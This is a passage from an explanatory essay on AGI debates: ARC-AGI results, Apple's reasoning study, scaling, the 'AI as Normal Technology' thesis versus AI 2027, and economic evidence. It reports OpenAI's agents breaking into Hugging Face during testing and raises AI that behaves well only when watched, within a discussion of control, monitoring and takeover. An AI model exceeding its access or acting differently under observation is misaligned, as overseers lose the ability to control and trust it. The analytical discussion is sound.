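| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

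In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. In the developer's setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses long histories. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup had made GPT-5.6 look far worse than it was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. That seems fair, since people also remember their earlier reasoning while they play.

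The organisers wrongly predicted that AI would need many more moves than people, even after it learned to finish the games. For comparison, they had counted the moves used by about 500 members of the public. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote itself terse notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and it recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules. Chollet predicted the timing better. In February 2026 he guessed that models would master the games in about a year, or sooner if laboratories targeted them, and they did so that September.

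Sceptics can fairly ask whether laboratories trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 listed the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the previous model. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that this did not rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

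A competition entry described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives some evidence against these arguments. It used a free Chinese model on a single graphics card, without internet access or training on the test games, and scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The system guessed at the rules, tried a few moves, and saved confirmed rules and failed guesses in files for later. For the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Frieder's agents wrote small programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples.

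That method resembles one Chollet had recommended. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he favoured combining neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits the examples. He was right that larger models alone would not be enough. But in these systems a language model writes the programs, so the results are evidence against the view that progress would need something other than language models.

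Passing the ARC-AGI tests doesn't prove that a system has AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, but its games have fixed rules and definite endings. Its researchers are preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, to test whether AI can invent ideas as well as apply them. Still, AI took five years to beat the first version, little more than one year to beat the second and about five months to beat the third.

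### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six Apple researchers, led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes

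2^N − 1

moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The rules stay the same, so anyone who has grasped the method can in principle continue for as long as patience lasts.

The Apple group compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, both failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled small Tower of Hanoi puzzles well but never solved one with ten discs. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers supplied the exact method for solving the tower, the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting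 "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus asked in a headline whether the study was a knockout blow.

A reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* appeared within days, credited to Alex Lawsen and Anthropic's Claude Opus model. It pointed out that a complete list of moves for a large tower would not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. Models did well at fifteen discs when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves. The reply also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, have no solution, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen later said he had written the piece partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but the objection to the river puzzles is correct.

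The token limit explains only part of the result. At about eight tokens per move, a ten-disc puzzle takes roughly 8,000 tokens, well within the limit. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests and let the models work in stages. The models still had difficulty at about eight discs, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

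In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They had several copies of a small, cheap language model vote on each move. At an error rate of one move in a thousand, LeCun's formula would put the chance of success at almost zero, but voting removed the errors before they could accumulate. The result is less impressive as a feat of reasoning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the models only carried it out.

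Apple's experiment therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which lost their place in long, repetitive work when they had no tools. Most people would also make a mistake listing 1,023 moves from memory, and would want paper to keep track. Current agents write programs for such work. When Astra could run code in a sandbox, it wrote a maze solver for one of the ARC games and extended it to handle combat and moving patrols as it met them. The study did not predict when the weakness would disappear, but its suggestion of a fundamental barrier now looks wrong for any system that can use a computer.

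### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five colleagues offered a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any feasible amount of time. They argued that the problem is intractable, meaning that every method for solving it becomes impractically slow as the problem grows.

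The proof imagines an engineer with a perfect machine-learning method and unlimited access to honest examples of what people do in different situations. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that does slightly better than guessing. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) the set of those that would pass as human in situation s, the requirement is

P[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

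Suppose a program has ten possible replies to a question, two of which would pass as human. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε. Van Rooij and colleagues set the target this low because if even this is intractable, full human-like behaviour must be too.

They then relied on an earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. Some sets of data fit a short program perfectly, and for others no short program beats guessing. Hirahara had shown that no fast method can tell the two kinds apart, unless computers can quickly solve a huge class of problems that nearly all experts believe they cannot. An engineer with a fast, general method for learning human-like programs could tell them apart by running the method on the data and checking whether the resulting program beat guessing. So if the experts are right, no such method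 exists.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the main gap in the proof in 2024. The proof assumes that examples of human behaviour could follow any pattern, including the hardest ones a mathematician can construct. With a good cipher, for example, someone who sees a million scrambled messages still can't learn to predict the next one. Human behaviour is far more regular, since people answer similar questions in similar ways, and neural networks are good at finding that kind of similarity. Guerzhoy argued that repairing the proof would require a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of what particular learning methods can easily learn.

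The low target is also a problem for the argument, because if people's actual behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst case, no practical system could beat guessing by a useful margin. Chatbots produce acceptable replies far more often than random text would, so human conversation can't be among the worst cases. Van Rooij and colleagues call existing systems "decoys" that only look human-like, but their formal requirement concerns behaviour alone. Their theorem may well be correct about learning in general, but it doesn't show that learning from human data is intractable. They never claimed that AGI is impossible in principle.

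### The dispute over scaling

Most companies in the field have bet on scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computing. The bet drew on a 2020 study in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token. When data and model size were no obstacle, loss fell smoothly as computing C grew:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing (2^20). Both sides accept that returns to scale have always diminished in this sense, but they disagree about whether small reductions in loss keep bringing useful new abilities.

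In his March 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that the scaling laws were only patterns that had held for a while, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics, about twice GPT-3's score. Marcus's forecast of a wall was wrong for the next few years, but GPT-4 still invented facts and reasoned unreliably, which he had also predicted.

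Chollet's case looked stronger by 2025. GPT-4.5 had taken an enormous amount of computing to train and still scored zero on ARC-AGI-2. In the abstract of a talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". In the 2026 competition, according to Faisal, a model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 36% on the same test. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters. In a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

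Three well-known researchers expressed doubts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast within about two months. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in September 2025. This surprised people because supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that methods that take advantage of more computing power beat those built on human knowledge. Sutton replied that language models also rely on human knowledge, since they copy what people have written. In his view, they have no goals in the world and do not learn from the results of their actions.

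In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. He had just written a small chatbot system and found that coding agents helped little, because the code was unlike what they had seen on the internet. He also said that models could not retain what a user taught them from one day to the next. In November Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He thought models generalised far worse than people, but expected that in five to twenty years there would be a system that learns as well as a person.

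None of the three thought AGI was impossible, and Sutskever's estimated range for its arrival begins in 2030. Their doubts were mainly about the method, so their remarks give limited support to the view that AI will remain an ordinary tool for the rest of the century. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, however, saw no sign in a debate with LeCun that progress was slowing. Brown pointed to olympiad problems that models had solved without having seen them in training, and compared training to evolution, where a simple rule applied at great scale produced complex life. LeCun answered that the models still lacked a basic understanding of physical reality.

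By then, developers were also using more computing for reinforcement learning and for letting models reason longer before answering. This also has diminishing returns. On the first ARC test, using 172 times as much computing only cut o3's failure rate from 24% to 12.5%. But later models broke this pattern. In the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting for about $38,000, and 62.7% at its highest setting for about $26,000.

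Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of this. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. His complaint about memory, and Sutton's about learning from experience, are harder to judge from test scores. The agents that do well on ARC-AGI-3 learn a game by writing notes, without any change to the underlying model. Notes were enough for Frieder's system during a nine-hour run, but a new employee spends months learning a job, and much of what they learn is hard to write down.

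## "AI as Normal Technology": the essay of April 2025 and its critics

Knowledge that people pick up at work and never write down is also one reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable AI to change the economy slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute bases its argument on how AI spreads and how people can control it, so most of the test results that proved earlier sceptics wrong do not weaken that argument.

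### What they mean by "normal"

As a description, "normal" means that present AI is a tool, and that people who picture it as a humanlike mind will misjudge its effects on society. As a prediction, it means that AI will remain a tool for as far ahead as Narayanan and Kapoor think anyone can usefully see. They offer this as the median outcome, without attaching a probability. As a prescription, it means that people should keep AI a tool, which they believe requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

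Narayanan and Kapoor deny that technology determines its own future. They expect AI to stay a tool partly because they think people will choose to keep it one, as the essay recommends. If a government ignored their advice, let AI systems run its power grid unsupervised and lost control of them, their forecast would still have been wrong.

"AI as Normal Technology" makes no claim about what will come after the advanced AI it describes. It compares its position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about industrial society but would have wasted time trying to predict electricity.

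### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Something different holds AI back at each of the four stages on its way from the laboratory to the economy.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers invent techniques such as the language model | Computing costs, slow experiments in the real world, crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build tools that customers can rely on | Costly errors, private data, knowledge that nobody has written down |
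| Early adoption | Individuals learn when and how to use the tools | Habit, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and governments reorganise | Regulation, old procedures, the need for many people to change together |

The number of AI research papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ideas improve at that rate. They cite a study in which Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to gain attention in fields that publish more.

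Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the step from methods to products. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so companies expanded the practice cautiously, over more than two decades. They call the general problem the capability-reliability gap. An agent that books the right flight 19 times out of 20 works well in a demonstration, but at a travel agency it would get 50 bookings in every thousand wrong.

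Benchmark scores can hide this gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam rewards recalling and applying memorised material, which is what language models do best. A lawyer preparing a filing for a real client has no answer key, and reasonable colleagues may disagree about the strategy.

Where mistakes are serious, use can lag behind invention by decades. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a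 doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

Elsewhere, the limit is how much people use the tools they have. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The essay puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, implying that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of factory electrification.

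Suppose that a change in banking takes 30 years: two for research, three for product development, five for staff to get used to the product and 20 for banks and regulators to reorganise. If AI cut the research time to nothing, the change would still take 28 years. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect such changes to take decades even if AI's abilities grow fast. But the 28-year figure holds only if AI doesn't shorten the later stages, and an AI that could build the product, train the staff and draft the new procedures would shorten them.

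### Intelligence, power and human ability

People who warn about superintelligence often rank animals, humans and future AI on a single scale of intelligence, with AI far above humans and animals near the bottom. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can measure intelligence on one scale. They think power is what matters, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and power depends partly on what other people permit. A model might plan drug trials better than any doctor and still be unable to run one, because no regulator would allow it.

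In a follow-up essay about AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the distinction to the definition of "powerful AI" given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, ordering materials and giving directions to people. A system can have the ability to prove theorems on its own, but to order materials it needs somebody to give it an account and a budget.

"AI as Normal Technology" also denies that biology limits human performance. It argues that people owe their abilities to tools and accumulated learning, and that AI is one more tool. Progress in AI therefore raises the level of human performance that AI would have to beat.

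The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a very capable system can gain power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Companies also have a reason to give agents accounts and budgets, because agents that have them can do more of the work.

### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real tasks at which people fall far enough short of what is possible for AI to outclass them as it does in chess. As one test of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. As another, they predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

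Their reason is that events are partly random, so some error is unavoidable, and skilled people are already close to that limit. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, makes the idea exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's real probability is p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

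p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even the most skilled forecaster is left with an average squared error of p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability. In an evenly balanced election, p is 0.5 and the lowest possible average is 0.25. A team that gives one candidate a 60% chance averages 0.26, so even a perfect AI could beat that team by only 0.01.

However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that read every poll and local newspaper might find good reason to put the candidate's chance at 90%. If that confidence was justified, its average score would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data lowers the irreducible error, but they still expect a trained team with fairly simple software to get nearly as much out of the data as an AI could.

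Neither prediction has a deadline or a threshold for a "meaningful" lead. The persuasion prediction is also narrow, since a chatbot that changes people's minds about a tax would refute it only if they then acted against their own interests. A forecasting contest needs a rule about which tools the human team may use. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison, but a team that can consult the same AI can copy its answer and never lose. The original wording is a fairer test because it allows the team only simple tools.

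### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor describe ways of controlling AI that fall between isolating a system and having a person approve everything it does, the two options that much of the debate assumes. Auditors can check a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring software can alert staff when the system starts to behave unexpectedly. Computer security already has a principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. A scheduling assistant, for example, would have access to a calendar but not to the company's bank account. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time on this kind of supervision.

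Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to misuse. Criminals can use a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. A model can't easily distinguish such an email from an honest one without a lot of information about who is asking for it and why. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on spam filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff who know what to look for. They don't oppose training models to refuse harmful requests, but they don't want safety to depend on it.

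Some people fear that an AI could follow an order so literally that it causes a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a system would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. They add that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI they can't oversee, and that regulators can strengthen those reasons. Trying AI on minor jobs first should catch a system that takes orders too literally, but it is a weaker safeguard against one that behaves well only while people are watching.

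### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to build resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their examples include early-warning systems, rules requiring companies to report accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also want software companies to use AI to find flaws in their own products before attackers do. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

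The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Governments could restrict exports of chips, require a licence to train large models or ban the release of open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such rules to fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also think the rules would leave society dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials and laboratory equipment, which a terrorist needs with or without AI.

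The AI policy researcher Toner reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but takes the danger more seriously. Toner accepts that terrorists with advanced AI might kill thousands or even millions of people, but thinks a strict nonproliferation regime would damage freedom and still not work. Toner calls resilience a better approach, but not a perfect one.

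The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's economic effects but rejected their view of its safety. He thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in an article also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who did not cause them or bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rival countries can match the best models within months.

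In the same article, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse. Safety depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on whether governments pay for the defences. The two complain that governments have been reluctant to pay.

To build resilience, the essay cautiously recommends some measures, such as promoting open-weight models, that would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently, but a government that stops promoting open models can't take back the ones people have already downloaded.

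### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox summarise its possible endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Henry Farrell notes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that the columnist Ezra Klein used the scenario and the Princeton essay to represent two visions of the coming years.

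Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that cautious hospitals are a poor guide to it. Shortly before they wrote, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it questions.

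The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, who is a doctor, finds the figure believable. The Princeton guide of September 2025 cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The doctors were probably asked different questions, so neither figure is enough to establish how fast medicine is changing.

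In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why adoption feels so fast even though, in their view, people are slow to change how they work. In the 1990s, people came to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

The AI Futures Project's strongest objection is that the average firm may not matter. The most important users in *AI 2027* are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. AI companies understand their own models, face little regulation and can use a new one immediately. If this speeds up research enough to produce a superintelligence, the companies could use it to get past other barriers, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. The history of factories and hospitals is weak evidence against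 this scenario, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their view that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the software. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission from an argument about arms races.

The two sides also disagree about how much practice a machine needs. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades. Self-driving cars took that long because they learned little from each example, and later systems may learn more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the practice to stay slow, because much of the knowledge exists only inside particular organisations and society won't allow unlimited experiments on people. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, has the subtitle "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" No laboratory can produce AGI by itself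 if an AI must spend years inside each industry to learn its work, but this limit mostly disappears if the AI learns as quickly as a good trainee.

Alexander and his colleagues also see no reason to think that today's best people are near the limit of performance. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to identify unusually accurate forecasters, and at any earlier stage an observer could have mistaken the current best for the limit. They add that evolution did not select people for accurate election forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misses their point, since they had argued that human ability comes from tools and training. Both sides expect people to improve, but they disagree about whether an AI working alone could far outperform a well-equipped team, which a scored contest could answer.

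The AI Futures Project borrows a joke to answer the claim that superintelligence is too vague to discuss. By the same reasoning, no machine could be larger than a person, because "large" might refer to height, weight or volume. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is larger by all three measures.

They accept that control would help while AI is close to human level, but doubt that it would work on a much more capable AI. They compare the problem to espionage. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that an employee is working for Russia. It needs employees whose goals it can trust, and the equivalent for AI is alignment. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that control without alignment would stay easy if AI became much more capable than the people and software monitoring it.

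The remaining dispute is about how to act when nobody knows the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research might show that it is. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They would not base restrictive laws on estimates of such a risk, because the estimates differ by orders of magnitude and nobody can check them. They calculated that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who always knows the true odds from one who never gives any event less than a 1% chance.

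The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 a global COVID-19 pandemic was also a prediction that rested on unproven assumptions, and that governments that waited for proof acted too late. A review in Jotwell draws the opposite lesson from the essay, that anything people do now to prepare for superintelligence will prove misdirected. That is a reason to avoid detailed rules for machines nobody has built, but not to put off general preparations such as outside audits and accident reports, which both sides want.

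Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point, because they thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other. When the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe the future, they said that 2027 would look much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035 or 2045, on the grounds that only people who expect superintelligence find such scenarios useful. This is consistent with their doubts about forecasting, but it leaves a student choosing a career, or a government planning pensions, with little guidance. They also warn that the two outlooks are hard to combine, so if theirs is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

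In 2026 the *AI 2027* team published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they think should happen instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox write that in this scenario the American and Chinese governments reach a verified deal and economic growth still roughly doubles every year. Even this slower future is far from what Narayanan and Kapoor call normal.

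### Objections to the word

Some later critics attack the label itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that the Princeton essay remains popular mainly because people wish it were true. It also argues that AI is not merely a tool and that the Princeton essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing. The explanation for the essay's popularity may be fair, but it is not evidence about AI, and people can also be drawn to dramatic predictions.

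Others find "normal" a misnomer because Narayanan has described a future in which AI systems could make most of a chief executive's big decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. In the guide they say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it would not have shown what they were arguing against. They also say they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that they sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI in the first group.

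Audrey Watters objects from the other side that the label "normal technology" invites people to accept AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they stress people's power to choose. But Watters has identified a real limit of the essay, because they agree with AI's promoters that it is not going away and don't consider a future in which people refuse it altogether. Still, if AI spreads over decades, a school or a hospital has more time to turn down a particular use than it would in the world of *AI 2027*.

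### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, then drafted a joint statement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement.

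The most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if somebody develops and deploys it within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

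On safety, both sides say that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AI should not run critical systems by itself and that companies should submit to independent audits. Both also consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous. They disagree about what happens later, because *AI 2027* predicts that every form of control other than alignment will fail once AI becomes superhuman.

Some of the forecasts that both sides shared have held up poorly. Both expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, at least, that stopped being true within a year. They also wrote that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods until strong AGI arrived. In May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. They found that the prompt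 was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that there was growing evidence of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of task, with little or no help. Either strong AGI is closer than both sides thought, or AI can stop resembling an ordinary tool well before strong AGI arrives.

Other shared forecasts have held up or are still open. The group thought AI could beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and progress on the ARC tests has been consistent with that. They also said they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

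### Whether the thesis is almost tautological

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce their thesis to the claim that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, and that people therefore have many chances to shape the results. They call this a very weak claim and say many readers find it almost tautological.

An invention adds nothing to economic output until people use it, and *AI 2027* would agree. But the essay's conclusions depend on much more than that. The stages after invention must take decades, the obstacles outside the software must hold even if AI improves itself, and controlling AI without aligning it must be fairly easy. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the economic point is true.

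Even the modest version is doubtful as a claim about risk, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. Counting a test as a kind of deployment would save the claim, but then the long interval between development and deployment, which was supposed to give people time to act, can disappear.

Alexander has since proposed a measure that could settle much of the dispute over diffusion. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI becoming able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. A gap of twenty years would clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, while a gap of two would refute it. Alexander leaves some room for dates past 2045, partly because he respects people who think as they do.

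The control argument would be much weaker if a system caused a disaster even though it had passed careful audits, was monitored, and had only the access it needed. An accident at a company that had skipped these precautions would be less evidence against the argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor never said that careless companies were safe. It would still be evidence against their expectation that businesses will be careful for commercial reasons.

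The test in the joint statement, strong AGI within a decade, may be the hardest to apply, although it sounds the most decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they have written that people may not know whether somebody has built it even after the fact. They could therefore accept that a system performs very well in the laboratory but deny that it is strong AGI until employers have relied on it for years. The prediction about election forecasting avoids this problem because it can be checked against election results.

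## Evidence from workplaces and the economy, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can measure the diffusion gap that Alexander proposed until AI can do most knowledge work. In the meantime, economists have measured AI's effects on the speed of work, pay, hiring and output. Nearly all of this evidence bears on the diffusion argument. Much of it describes AI that was already a year or two old when the results came out, which is a bigger drawback than it would be in a study of railways because AI changes faster.

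### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate of a small effect comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated that year, he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. His first draft put the figure at 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's reply, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), called a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible but pointed out that Acemoglu meant only about 0.07% a year.

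Acemoglu relied on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that gives the effect of many small savings on a whole economy:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He took the share of tasks from two studies. One estimated that AI could help with about 20% of the tasks in American jobs. The other found that companies could profitably automate about 23% of the tasks that computer vision could technically perform. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with office writing and customer support suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying that by the 4.6% share of tasks gives 0.66%.

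The 23% is the weakest of these numbers. A company may have to pay for a vision system built specifically to inspect its bread rolls, but it can use the same language model for letters, spreadsheets and customer complaints. Only this number differs in the table.

| Share of suitable tasks worth giving to AI | Share of all tasks | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 4.6% | 0.66% |
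| 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.9% |

The estimate more than quadruples, to 2.9% over a decade, but that is still less than 0.3% a year. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. To add one percentage point a year at Acemoglu's rate of saving, AI would have to reach about 70% of all tasks. His conclusion can therefore hold despite a large error in either the share of tasks or the saving per task, but not in both. If AI saved 40% of the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be 20% over the decade.

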